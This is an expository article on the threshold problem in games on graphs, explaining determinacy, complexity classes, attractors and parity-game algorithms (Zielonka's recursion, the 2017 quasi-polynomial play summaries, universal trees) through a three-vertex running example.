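# The threshold problem in games on graphs: deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff

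## Games on graphs and the threshold question

In a game on a graph, two players move a token along the edges of a directed graph without end. Each vertex belongs to one of the players, who picks the token's next edge whenever it is there. The token's route determines the result, which may be a win for one player or a sum that one player pays the other. The threshold problem is to decide whether a player can guarantee at least a given payoff, whatever the opponent does. Much of the research on these games concerns how fast a computer can decide this, which depends a good deal on how the rules turn an endless route into a result.

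The idea of a guaranteed payoff predates games on graphs. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in a finite game between two players with opposed interests who may randomise their choices, the most that one player can guarantee to win on average equals the least to which the other can hold that player. This number is the value of the game, and it is central to the book that von Neumann wrote with Oskar Morgenstern, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Lloyd Shapley extended the idea in 1953 to stochastic games, which pass through a series of states. In each state both players choose at the same time, one pays the other, and the next state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on their choices. If the players instead move one at a time and their moves alone determine the next state, the result is a game on a graph.

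Logicians arrived at the same games from a different problem. In 1957 Alonzo Church asked for a method that would take a logical specification of how a circuit should respond to an endless stream of inputs and build such a circuit whenever one exists. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber found a method in 1969 by modelling the problem as a game between the circuit and the source of its inputs. Program synthesis, the modern form of Church's problem, is still the main use of the theory. *Graph games and reactive synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) describes its aim as turning specifications in temporal logic (a logic for statements about what happens over time) into correct reactive systems, which continually respond to their surroundings. *Computer aided synthesis* (Bruyère, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot, which controls the speed of a plane but not the weather. The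 autopilot is one player and the weather the other, the vertices are the possible configurations, and a strategy that succeeds against all weather is a correct autopilot. If the specification also limits fuel consumption or response time, the designer has a threshold problem with numerical payoffs. The same models have also appeared in optimisation, reinforcement learning, model theory and set theory, according to *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), a book-length account of the field.

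### Arenas, plays and strategies

Player 1 wants to reach the threshold, and Player 2 is the opponent. They play on an *arena*, which consists of a finite set V of vertices and a set E of directed edges. V is divided into V₁, which belongs to Player 1, and V₂, which belongs to Player 2. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move. Both players see every move, they never move at the same time, and nothing in the game is random.

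The running example has three vertices. Each edge has a *weight*, the amount Player 1 gains when the token crosses it (a negative weight is a loss). Each vertex has a whole-number *priority*, which matters only for a win-or-lose scoring rule.

| Vertex | Owner | Priority | Outgoing edges, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Player 1 | 2 | to a: 1; to b: 6 |
| b | Player 2 | 1 | to a: −2; to c: 0 |
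| c | Player 1 | 3 | to b: 3 |

Each player has a choice at only one vertex. At a, Player 1 can take the loop for a small, steady gain, or take the edge to b for a large gain, which gives Player 2 the next move. At b, Player 2 can send the token back to a or on to c, from which it can only return to b.

A *play* is the infinite path that the two players produce. One play starts at a, goes to b, and then alternates between c and b forever. It is a *lasso*, a finite path followed by one cycle that repeats forever. Lassos matter to algorithms because they can be written down in full by giving the path and the cycle. Many plays are not lassos. If Player 2 always moves from b to a, Player 1 can go round the loop at a once before the first trip to b, twice before the second, three times before the third, and so on. The play then never settles into a repeating pattern.

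A *strategy* for a player is a rule that determines the player's move in every situation where they might have to make one. Formally, a strategy σ₁ of Player 1 is a function that maps each finite path ending in a vertex of V₁ to an edge leaving that vertex. A play is *consistent* with σ₁ if, whenever the token is on a vertex of V₁, it moves along the edge that σ₁ assigns to the path so far. Given a start vertex and a strategy for each player, exactly one play is consistent with both strategies, and it is called their *outcome*.

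There are infinitely many finite paths, so a strategy in this general sense is an infinite object, and no computer could store an arbitrary one. Two restricted kinds are more manageable. A *positional* strategy depends only on the current vertex, so a list with one edge for each of the player's vertices describes it. "At a, always go to b" is positional. A *finite-memory* strategy is one that a machine with finitely many states can carry out. At each move, the machine updates its state and chooses the next edge based on its state and the current vertex. "Go to b on the first visit to a, and take the loop on every later visit" is finite-memory but not positional. Its machine needs only two states, one for before the first visit and one for after it.

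### Objectives, payoffs and thresholds

The result of a play is commonly defined by an objective or a payoff function. An *objective* is a set Ω of plays that Player 1 wins; Player 2 wins all others. A *payoff function* f gives each play a number, possibly plus or minus infinity, which Player 1 tries to maximize and Player 2 tries to minimize. Both settings are *zero-sum*, meaning that if Player 1 receives f, Player 2 receives −f.

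The outcome of the lasso from a to b and then round the cycle through c depends on the objective. Under the *parity* objective, Player 1 wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The cycle visits priorities 1 and 3, and the larger is odd, so Player 1 loses this play. The weights along the play are 6, 0, 3, 0, 3, and so on. The *mean payoff* is their long-run average, which is 3/2 because the cycle earns 3 every two steps and the opening 6 does not affect the limit. The *discounted sum* multiplies the weight at step i, counting from zero, by the i-th power of a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 1/2, the sum is 6 + 3/4 + 3/16 + … = 7, most of which comes from the opening move. These results are for a single play, which Player 2 may not go along with, whereas the threshold problem concerns what Player 1 can enforce.

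Stated in full, it runs as follows.

*Given:* an arena, a payoff function f, a start vertex v and a threshold μ.

*Question:* does Player 1 have a strategy σ₁ such that f(ρ) ≥ μ for every play ρ that starts at v and is consistent with σ₁?

This is Bruyère's formulation, with the quantifiers in the order "there is a strategy such that, for all plays". *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) instead quantifies over Player 2's strategies, requiring a strategy σ₁ such that for all σ₂ the outcome of the two is a win. The two versions are equivalent because any play consistent with σ₁ is the outcome of σ₁ against some strategy of Player 2, namely one that makes Player 2's moves in that play. The order of the quantifiers appears to matter, since Player 1 has to commit to a complete strategy before knowing Player 2's, although that strategy may include a reply to everything Player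 2 could do.

A threshold μ turns a payoff function f into an objective for Player 1, the set of all plays whose payoff is at least μ. The threshold problem for f is whether Player 1 has a winning strategy for this objective. Bertrand and colleagues speak of "a qualitative game in disguise", where *qualitative* games are won or lost and *quantitative* games have numerical payoffs. Conversely, any objective Ω can be expressed as a threshold problem by giving each play in Ω the payoff 1, every other play the payoff 0, and setting the threshold to 1. Whether a program can avoid a deadlock forever and whether it can keep its average energy use within a limit are therefore questions of the same logical form, and theorems about winning strategies cover both.

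The translation also makes it easy to combine the two. In a mean-payoff parity game, Player 1 must satisfy a parity objective and also achieve a high enough mean payoff. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* expresses this goal either as the intersection of the parity objective with the set of plays whose mean payoff reaches the threshold, or as a single payoff function that equals the mean payoff if the parity objective holds and minus infinity if it fails. Both give the same winning plays for any finite threshold. Bruyère's version of the definition requires only a set of possible results and an order on them, so payoffs need not be numbers.

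### Value and determinacy

Raising the threshold shrinks the set of winning plays, so a strategy that guarantees 5 also guarantees 4. For a fixed game and start vertex the answers to the threshold problem therefore run in one direction: yes for low thresholds, then no from some point on. That point is the *value* of the game at v. As a formula, where f(σ₁, σ₂) stands for the payoff of the outcome from v,

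val(v) = sup over σ₁ of inf over σ₂ of f(σ₁, σ₂).

The inner infimum is the worst payoff Player 1 can get with the strategy σ₁. The supremum is the best of these worst cases, or their least upper bound if there is no best one.

A player may have no best payoff that they can guarantee. Suppose that Player 1 sits alone at a vertex with a loop and an exit, and that the payoff is n/(n + 1) for leaving after n turns of the loop and 0 for never leaving. By waiting long enough, Player 1 can guarantee any number below 1, so the value is 1. But no strategy earns 1, because leaving after any finite number of turns gives less than 1 and staying forever gives 0. A strategy that guarantees exactly the value is *optimal*, and one that guarantees the value minus ε is *ε-optimal*. In this game Player 1 has an ε-optimal strategy for every positive ε but no optimal one. The questions "can Player 1 guarantee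 μ?" and "is the value at least μ?" can therefore have different answers. At μ = 1, the answer to the first is no and the answer to the second is yes. Bertrand and colleagues treat them as two computational problems and note that they coincide whenever optimal strategies exist. Optimal strategies do exist for mean payoff and discounted sum on a finite arena, so the two problems are the same for those payoffs.

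Threshold questions can also be used to approximate the value by binary search. In the running example, the smallest weight is −2 and the largest is 6, so every long-run average lies between them. The first question uses the midpoint, 2, as the threshold. If the answer is yes, the value is between 2 and 6, and if it is no, the value is between −2 and 2. Each further question halves the interval again, and after ten answers it is shorter than 0.01.

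A game is *determined* if from each vertex one of the players has a winning strategy. Both players cannot have one from the same vertex, because playing the two strategies against each other would produce a play that is both a win and a loss. In some games neither player has one. In rock-paper-scissors, where the players choose at the same moment, any fixed choice by one player loses to some choice by the other. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that every turn-based game of perfect information with a Borel objective is determined. The Borel sets are built through complements and countable unions and intersections from sets of plays that share a given finite opening, and they include every objective that matters here. For the threshold problem, the theorem means that whenever Player 1 cannot guarantee μ, Player 2 has a strategy that keeps the payoff below μ on every play. The order of the quantifiers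 therefore does not matter, because if Player 1 could beat each strategy of Player 2 separately, Player 2 would have no winning strategy and so Player 1 would have one. The value is also the same for both players. Let x be the value, if finite, and take any ε > 0. Player 1 cannot guarantee x + ε, so Player 2 can keep the payoff below x + ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the best bound that Player 2 can enforce or approach is also x.

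### The vocabulary of computational cost

Martin's theorem does not establish which player wins or what a winning strategy looks like, so Bruyère studies the threshold problem algorithmically. Computer scientists classify algorithmic problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, relative to the length of the input. Here the input is a description of the arena, the objective or payoff, and the threshold.

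A yes-or-no problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length. It is in NP if every input whose answer is yes has a *certificate*, which is evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a certificate may be much harder than checking it. A problem is in coNP if every input whose answer is no has such a certificate. The class UP contains the problems in NP whose certificates can be defined so that each yes input has exactly one valid certificate. Every problem in P is in UP, and every problem in UP is in NP, but nobody knows whether P equals NP. Fortnow (2026) explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that if they were equal, one could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

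PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It includes NP and coNP, since an algorithm can try all certificates one after another, reusing the same memory. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in at most doubly exponential time, 2^(2^p(n)), where p is a polynomial and n is the input length. This bound grows so fast that it has 309 digits when p(n) is only 10.

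Membership in a class puts an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Lower limits come from *reductions*, which turn each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it is also in the class itself. A completeness result therefore settles where a problem belongs. One example concerns games with many players, each of whom ranks plays using an automaton. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium (a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) is PSPACE-hard and in 2EXPTIME. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the lower limit was the right one. Problems exactly as hard as solving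 parity games, up to polynomial-time reductions, are called *Parity-complete*. The label is useful because nobody has shown parity games complete for any of the standard classes.

In games with weights, the input length depends on how many digits the weights have. The number one million has only seven digits, or twenty in binary, but an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the largest weight may need a million steps for it, and each further binary digit doubles the time. Such an algorithm is called *pseudo-polynomial* because its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but exponential in the number of their digits. Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* describes a pseudo-polynomial method for mean-payoff games, which is fast when the weights are small. A *strongly polynomial* algorithm performs a number of arithmetic operations that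 depends only on how many numbers the input contains, not on how long they are. Linear programming, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints, has had polynomial algorithms for decades, but the number of operations they perform grows with the length of the numbers. Finding a strongly polynomial one was a famous open problem until OpenAI resolved it in November 2026, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

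*Quasi-polynomial* time lies between polynomial and exponential time. An algorithm of this kind takes at most about n raised to a power of log n steps on an input of length n. The simplest such bound is n to the power log n. With logarithms to base 2, an input of length 1,024 gives 1,024 to the tenth power, or 2 to the power 100. That is too many steps to run in practice, but far fewer than the exponential bound of 2 to the power 1,024. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity, mean-payoff and stochastic games.

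### Positional strategies as certificates

The natural certificate for a yes answer to the threshold problem is a winning strategy. An arbitrary strategy is infinite, so it cannot serve as a certificate, but a positional strategy is short because it lists only one edge per vertex of Player 1. Checking a positional strategy reduces to a question about paths in a graph. The check starts by deleting every edge that leaves a vertex of Player 1 and is not on the list. The infinite paths from v in the remaining graph are exactly the plays consistent with the strategy, so, as Bertrand and colleagues note, the strategy wins from v if and only if all of those paths satisfy the objective.

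Suppose Player 1 chooses the edge from a to b in the running example. This removes the loop at a and leaves four edges, which form one cycle through a and b and another through b and c. Every infinite path from a interleaves these two cycles. For parity or mean payoff, it is enough to check each cycle separately. If both meet the demand, so does any mixture of them, and if one fails, Player 2 can reach it and repeat it forever. A larger graph may have exponentially many cycles, but the checker need not list them. For a mean-payoff threshold μ, it can subtract μ from every weight and look for a cycle reachable from v whose new weights have a negative sum. Standard shortest-path methods find such a cycle, or show that there is none, in polynomial time.

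If Player 1 can win with a positional strategy whenever Player 1 can win at all, and the remaining question about paths is in P, then the threshold problem is in NP. If the same holds for Player 2, the problem is also in coNP, because by determinacy Player 2 has a winning strategy whenever Player 1 does not. Mean-payoff games satisfy both conditions, and Zwick and Paterson place their decision problem in both NP and coNP. A problem in both classes is probably not NP-complete, because an NP-complete problem in coNP would make the two classes equal, which few complexity theorists expect. Membership in both classes does not provide a fast algorithm, however. If Player 1 controls fifty vertices with two outgoing edges each, there are 2^50 positional strategies, or about 10^15, which is too many to try even though each is easy to check.

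Bertrand and colleagues show how to use an algorithm that only answers yes or no to find a winning strategy, for objectives where positional strategies suffice for Player 1. The procedure takes a vertex from which Player 1 wins, deletes half of its outgoing edges, and runs the algorithm again. If the answer is still yes, a winning edge remains; otherwise, one is among the deleted edges. The procedure keeps halving the set that contains a winning edge until one edge is left, then moves to the next vertex. Once the vertices from which Player 1 wins are known, this takes on the order of n · log(m/n) more calls to the algorithm for a graph with n vertices and m edges.

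Finite-memory strategies can serve as certificates in much the same way. The checker combines the vertices of the arena with the states of the machine that implements the strategy to form a larger graph and examines its paths. But the certificate is as long as the description of the machine, and for some objectives the smallest machine that implements a winning strategy has exponentially many states, so writing the strategy down takes exponential time.

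## Reachability and parity objectives

In a *reachability* game, Player 1 wins if the token ever enters a given set T of target vertices. Solving the game means finding Player 1's *winning region*, the set of vertices from which Player 1 can force the token into T. The algorithms for harder objectives repeatedly use the method for finding this region as a subroutine.

### Attractors

The computation runs backwards from T. Player 1 has already won on T itself. One step back are the vertices from which Player 1 can force the token into T on the next move. A vertex of Player 1 qualifies if at least one of its edges leads into T, and a vertex of Player 2 qualifies only if all of its edges do. For any set X of vertices, let

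Pre₁(X) = {v in V₁ : some edge from v leads into X} ∪ {v in V₂ : every edge from v leads into X}.

The computation starts with A₀ = T and repeats the step Aₖ₊₁ = T ∪ Pre₁(Aₖ). The sets can only grow, so in an arena with n vertices they stop changing after at most n − 1 steps. The final set is Player 1's *attractor* to T, written Attr₁(T). The *rank* of a vertex in the attractor is the smallest k for which Aₖ contains the vertex.

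The attractor is exactly Player 1's winning region. From a vertex of rank k + 1, Player 1 can move to a vertex of rank at most k, and Player 2 must do so. The rank therefore falls with every move until the token reaches T. Outside the attractor, Player 1 has no edge into it, since a vertex with such an edge would belong to it, and Player 2 always has an edge that stays outside. Player 2 can therefore keep the token outside forever. Both players need only positional strategies, and the argument proves determinacy for reachability without Martin's theorem.

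In the running example, Player 1 owns a and c, and each has an edge to b, so Attr₁({b}) contains all three vertices. Attr₁({c}) is just {c}, because the only edge into c comes from b, where Player 2 can go to a instead. Player 2's attractor is defined in the same way, with the players exchanged. Attr₂({c}) is {b, c}, because Player 2 can move from b to c, while Player 1 can avoid c from a by looping there.

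An implementation that rescans the graph after every step could take about n · m operations, where m is the number of edges. Bertrand and colleagues give a version that runs in time O(m), meaning at most a constant times m. For each Player 2 vertex, it counts the outgoing edges that lead into the set found so far. When a vertex joins the set, the algorithm goes through the edges that enter it. If an edge starts at a Player 1 vertex, that vertex joins too. If it starts at a Player 2 vertex, that vertex's count goes up by one, and the vertex joins once all its outgoing edges have been counted. Since each vertex joins at most once, the algorithm looks at each edge at most once.

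*Safety* objectives ask Player 1 to keep the token out of a set of bad vertices forever. This is reachability with the players exchanged, so Player 1 wins from exactly the vertices outside Player 2's attractor to the bad set. A *Büchi* objective asks Player 1 to bring the token to T infinitely often. If Attr₁(T) is the whole arena, Player 1 can do this by forcing one visit after another. Otherwise, Player 2 can avoid T forever from the vertices outside Attr₁(T), and so wins from every vertex in Player 2's attractor to these vertices. The algorithm deletes that attractor and starts again on the rest. It takes at most n rounds, each with two attractor computations, so it runs in O(m · n) time.

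In the running example with T = {c}, Player 1 wins the reachability game from c but loses the Büchi game from every vertex. A play that starts at c satisfies the reachability objective immediately. However, the only edge from c leads to b, and Attr₁({c}) contains neither a nor b, so Player 2 can prevent any return to c by always moving from b to a.

### The parity objective and where it comes from

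Parity objectives extend Büchi objectives. Each vertex has a priority, and Player 1 wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. A Büchi objective uses two priorities, with 2 on the vertices of T and 1 on all others. If some vertices are given priority 3, Player 1 must also ensure that the play visits them only finitely often, even if it visits T infinitely often. If priority 4 is added, Player 1 can win despite infinitely many visits to priority 3, provided that priority 4 also occurs infinitely often. Higher priorities override lower ones in the same way.

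The running example has priorities 2, 1 and 3 on a, b and c. From a, Player 1 wins by always taking the loop, since only priority 2 then occurs. From b or c, Player 2 wins by always moving from b to c. The token must return from c to b, so the play alternates between priorities 1 and 3, and the higher one is odd. Player 1 therefore loses by moving from a to b, although that edge earns 6 under the numerical payoffs.

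The parity condition arises naturally from the *modal mu-calculus*, a logic for describing systems that move between states. Its formulas define properties by recursion, using least fixed points, which must end after finitely many rounds, as in "p eventually holds", and greatest fixed points, which may continue forever, as in "p always holds". *Model checking*, the task of deciding whether a system satisfies a formula, becomes a game on pairs of a state and a subformula. Player 1 defends the formula and chooses at each "or", while Player 2 attacks it and chooses at each "and". If the play never ends, Player 1 wins exactly when the outermost recursion that recurs infinitely often is a greatest fixed point. This is a parity objective if greatest fixed points get even priorities, least fixed points get odd ones, and outer recursions get larger priorities than inner ones.

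There is also a polynomial-time translation in the other direction, so parity games and mu-calculus model checking are equally hard. In *Universal trees grow inside separating automata*, Czerwiński, Daviaud and colleagues (2018) add another equivalent problem, which is to decide whether a parity automaton on infinite trees accepts any tree. They also describe parity games as central to the algorithmic solutions to Church's synthesis problem. A faster algorithm for parity games would therefore speed up several kinds of verification.

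### Why positional strategies suffice

In 1991, Emerson and Jutla, and independently Mostowski, proved that parity games are *positionally determined*, meaning that from every vertex one of the players has a positional winning strategy. Bertrand and colleagues give a short argument that gradually removes Player 1's choices.

Suppose Player 1 can win from some vertex. If each of Player 1's vertices has a single outgoing edge, Player 1 has only one strategy, and it is positional. Otherwise, take a vertex v of Player 1 with at least two outgoing edges and colour some of them red and the rest blue. The red game is the arena without the blue edges at v, and the blue game is the arena without the red ones. If Player 1 wins from v in the full arena, Player 1 also wins from v in at least one of the red and blue games.

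To see this, assume that Player 1 wins neither. By determinacy, Player 2 has a winning strategy for the red game and one for the blue game, and can combine them in the full arena. Whenever Player 1 leaves v by a red edge, Player 2 resumes the red game where it last stopped and plays it until the token returns to v. Player 2 does the same with the blue game when Player 1 leaves by a blue edge. If Player 1 uses only one colour from some point on, the rest of the play continues a single red or blue play, which Player 2 wins. If Player 1 uses both colours infinitely often, the play interleaves an infinite red play with an infinite blue one. In each of them, the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is odd. In the combined play, it is the larger of these two odd numbers, so Player 2 wins again. Player 2 therefore wins from v in the full arena, which contradicts the assumption that Player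 1 does.

Player 1 can therefore give up one colour at v. If the play starts elsewhere, Player 1 follows the original winning strategy until the token reaches v, if it ever does, and then switches to the strategy for the smaller game. Player 1 still wins after the switch because a finite opening has no effect on a parity objective. Repeating the step removes edges until only one is left at each of Player 1's vertices. The same proof works for Player 2, with "even" in place of "odd". The proof relies on the fact that interleaving two lost plays gives a lost play. This is not true for the objective of visiting both a and c infinitely often, which is why some Muller conditions, a wider class of objectives, require memory.

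Since positional strategies suffice for both players, the certificate argument that places mean-payoff games in NP and coNP works for parity games too. Only the check on cycles differs. For a strategy of Player 1, the checker tests, for each odd priority p, whether some reachable cycle passes through a vertex of priority p and no vertex of higher priority. This takes polynomial time.

A game can have many positional winning strategies, so these certificates do not put the problem in UP, which requires exactly one valid certificate for each yes input. Marcin Jurdziński showed in 1998 that the problem is in both UP and coUP. He translated the parity game into a mean-payoff game, then into a discounted game, and used the discounted game's values as the certificate. These values are the only solution to a system of equations, so only one certificate is valid. Czerwiński and colleagues note that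 finding a winning strategy is also in CLS, a class of search problems that always have a solution. They take these results as a sign that it may be difficult to find compelling evidence that parity games are hard.

### Zielonka's recursive algorithm

Wieslaw Zielonka's 1998 algorithm, which builds on earlier work by Robert McNaughton, solves parity games using little more than attractors and recursion.

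1. Compute A, Player 1's attractor to the vertices of priority d.
2. Delete A and solve the remaining game by a recursive call. It has no vertex of priority d.
3. If Player 2 wins nowhere in the remaining game, declare Player 1 the winner from every vertex and stop.
4. Otherwise, let W be the region where Player 2 wins in the remaining game. Declare Player 2 the winner on Attr₂(W), computed in the game before the deletion of A. Delete Attr₂(W) from that game and return to step 1 with what is left.

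If d is odd, the players swap roles. The deletions never leave a vertex without an outgoing edge, since a vertex whose outgoing edges all lead into an attractor belongs to that attractor.

Step 3 is correct because Player 1 can combine two strategies, forcing a visit to priority d in A and following the strategy from the recursive call outside A. A play that enters A infinitely often sees d infinitely often, and d is the largest priority and even. Any other play eventually stays outside A, where Player 1 wins by the recursive strategy. Step 4 is correct because Player 1 has no edge from W into A, so Player 1 cannot use A to escape, and Player 2 still wins on W. Player 2 also wins on Attr₂(W) by forcing the token into W. Once the algorithm deletes Attr₂(W), Player 2 has no edge from the remaining vertices back into it. Player 1 may have such an edge but would lose by taking it, so the winning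 regions of the smaller game are also correct for the larger one.

In the running example the largest priority is 3, so the algorithm begins with the players' roles exchanged. Player 2's attractor to c is {b, c}, and deleting it leaves a with its loop. A recursive call finds that Player 1 wins there. Player 1's attractor to a is only {a}, because Player 2 can avoid a by moving from b to c. The algorithm assigns a to Player 1, deletes it, and starts again on b and c. Player 2's attractor to c now contains both remaining vertices, so Player 2 wins from both.

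The algorithm builds positional strategies from attractors and recursive calls. Each player gets a single strategy that wins from every vertex of their winning region, so the construction is another proof of positional determinacy.

Its weakness is repetition. The recursion can go d levels deep, and on each level the loop may run up to n times, because a round may delete only a few vertices, after which the algorithm solves an almost identical subgame from scratch. If f(n, d) is the number of recursive calls for n vertices and d priorities, Bertrand and colleagues derive

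f(n, d) ≤ f(n, d − 1) + f(n − 1, d) + 2,

where f(n, d − 1) covers the subgame without the top priority and f(n − 1, d) the next round of the loop. This gives O(nᵈ⁻¹) calls and a running time of O(m · nᵈ⁻¹), which is polynomial for any fixed d but exponential if d grows with n. Researchers have constructed families of games on which the algorithm really does take exponential time.

Strategy improvement, another popular method, starts with an arbitrary positional strategy and keeps switching to better edges. It usually finishes quickly, but Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which it takes exponentially many rounds. Czerwiński and colleagues recount how researchers used these examples to settle questions in other fields. John Fearnley adapted them to show that Howard's policy iteration, a standard method of stochastic planning since the 1960s, can also take exponentially many rounds.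 Until then, no known example had required more than linearly many. Friedmann, Hansen and Zwick then used the same ideas to show that natural randomised versions of the simplex method for linear programming can take more than polynomially many steps.

### The play summaries of 2017

Before 2017, improvements mostly reduced the exponent. McNaughton's bound of about n^d fell to about n^(d/2) and then n^(d/3), and other algorithms took about n^(√n) for games with many priorities. In 2017, Calude, Jain, Khoussainov, Li and Stephan found the first quasi-polynomial algorithm. Their paper, *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, replaces the infinite play with one that an observer can stop after finitely many moves.

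If Player 1 follows a positional winning strategy, every cycle that the token completes has an even largest priority, since Player 2 could otherwise repeat a bad cycle forever and win. An observer could therefore decide the winner from the largest priority on the first cycle. But to recognise a cycle, the observer has to remember which vertices the token has visited. A list of about n vertices can take exponentially many forms, so adding this memory to the arena would make the arena far too large.

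The 2017 algorithm keeps a much shorter summary. It tracks *i-sequences*, which are sequences of 2ⁱ vertices that the token has visited in order, possibly with others in between. The largest priority visited from each member of the sequence to the next, inclusive, must be even. For each i, the summary stores a single entry bᵢ rather than the vertices themselves. This entry is either empty or holds the largest priority visited from the end of the current i-sequence onward.

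When the token enters a vertex of priority p, the algorithm looks for the largest i that satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- p is even, bᵢ is empty or odd, and all entries below bᵢ are filled with even numbers;
- bᵢ is filled with a number smaller than p.

The algorithm then sets bᵢ to p and empties all lower entries. If no i qualifies, the summary does not change. Under the first condition, the algorithm joins the shorter sequences and adds the new vertex to form a sequence of length 2ⁱ. Under the second, it keeps the i-sequence and records that a larger priority has occurred since.

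The table shows the summary at each step of a play in the running example. Player 1 loops at a twice, goes to b, returns to a, and loops again.

| Vertex entered | Priority | b₂ | b₁ | b₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| a | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| a | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | – | 3 | – |
| b | 1 | – | 3 | – |
| a | 2 | – | 3 | 2 |
| a | 2 | – | 2 | – |

During the first three visits to a, the entries change like the digits of a binary counter, from 1 to 10 to 11. Priority 1 changes nothing, because both entries are already larger. The visit to c writes a 3 over b₁ and empties b₀. An odd priority now follows the old pair of vertices, so that pair can no longer be part of a longer sequence. In the last row, a new pair replaces it.

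The algorithm declares Player 1 the winner once it fills an entry bᵢ with 2ⁱ > 2n. A sequence this long must repeat a vertex, so it contains a cycle whose largest priority is even. (More than n members would be enough if vertices had owners. Calude and colleagues let the players alternate wherever the token is, so a vertex must recur with the same player to move.) In the running example, if Player 1 always loops at a, the eighth visit fills b₃ and ends the game, since 8 > 6.

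The rule never declares Player 1 the winner when Player 2 follows a positional winning strategy, because such a strategy allows no cycle whose largest priority is even. The rule also detects every play that Player 1 wins. Let c be the largest priority that occurs infinitely often in such a play, so c is even. Once all larger priorities have occurred for the last time, the summary can be read as a binary number, with a 1 for each entry that is even and at least c, and a 0 for every other entry. Calude and colleagues show that this number grows between any two successive visits to priority c, so a long enough sequence must eventually appear.

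This turns the parity game into a reachability game whose vertices are pairs of a vertex of the old arena and a summary. Player 1 tries to reach a pair whose summary indicates a win. The attractor algorithm can solve this game in time proportional to its number of edges, so the running time depends on the number of summaries. A summary has about log n entries of about log d bits each (logarithms are to base 2). For 1,024 vertices and 8 priorities, a summary has 13 entries of 4 bits, or 52 bits, while a list of the last 2,049 vertices would need more than 20,000 bits. The number of summaries is about n^(log d), up to a polynomial factor, and the algorithm runs in time O(n^(⌈log d⌉ + 6)), where ⌈log d⌉ is log d rounded up.

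If d is at most log n, the bound improves to O(n⁵). Because the filled entries never decrease from b₀ upwards, Calude and colleagues can write each summary in about 3 log n bits. Together the two cases give a bound of O(n⁵ + 2^(d log d + 6d)). The problem is therefore *fixed-parameter tractable* in the number of priorities, meaning that the exponent of n does not depend on d. In all earlier algorithms it grew with d. The improvement matters in applications, where d is often far smaller than n.

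The first version needed quasi-polynomial memory as well as time. Fearnley and colleagues and, separately, Jurdziński and Lazić soon reduced the memory to almost linear. Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues (2022) show in *A Recursive Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* that Zielonka's algorithm can also be made to run in quasi-polynomial time. A *dominion* of a player is a set of vertices from which that player can win without the token ever leaving the set. Each recursive call in their version only has to separate the two players' dominions up to given sizes, rather than solve a subgame completely. Three calls replace Zielonka's loop. The middle one works on a game without the top priority and keeps the size limits, while the other two halve the limit for one player. This is enough because the first two calls together remove more than half of any dominion of that player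 within the limit, which leaves at most half for the last call.

A limit of n can be halved only about log n times, which reduces the number of calls to a quasi-polynomial. In the experiments of Lehtinen and colleagues, however, the unmodified algorithm was usually faster. It was slower on families of games designed to be hard for it, so its exponential worst case seems to matter little on ordinary inputs.

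### Universal trees

Within a few years there were several quasi-polynomial algorithms based on seemingly unrelated ideas, but none was polynomial. The explanation involves trees that first appeared in an older method. A *progress measure* labels each vertex with a leaf of an ordered tree to certify that Player 1 wins from every vertex. If d is even, the tree has height d/2, with one level for each odd priority and the largest at the top. A leaf's address is therefore a list of d/2 coordinates, and addresses are compared in dictionary order.

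The labels must satisfy a condition on every edge of Player 2 and on one chosen edge from each vertex of Player 1. When the token leaves a vertex of priority p, the part of the label with the coordinates for odd priorities of at least p must not increase, and if p is odd it must decrease. Suppose the token goes round a cycle whose largest priority p is odd. The coordinates for p and above never increase along the way and decrease at least once, so the token cannot return to the label it started from. All cycles must therefore be even, and the chosen edges form a winning strategy. In the running example, no labels can satisfy the condition on b and c, because the top coordinate, for priority 3, would have to decrease on the way from c to b without increasing on the way back.

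Conversely, whenever Player 1 wins from every vertex, a progress measure exists. An algorithm can search for one by giving each vertex the smallest label and raising labels where the condition fails. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time depends on the number of leaves available as labels. A progress measure for n vertices uses at most n leaves, but their arrangement is not known in advance, so the algorithm needs a tree that contains every possible arrangement. An *(n, h)-universal tree* is an ordered tree into which every ordered tree of height h with at most n leaves embeds, where an embedding maps children to children and preserves the left-to-right order.

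In a tree of height 2 with three leaves, the root's branches can carry all three leaves, two and one, one and two, or one each. All four arrangements fit into a five-leaf tree whose root has three branches, with one, three and one leaves in that order. No tree with fewer leaves works, because one branch needs three leaves and the root needs at least two other branches. The obvious universal tree, in which every vertex above the leaves has three children, has nine leaves.

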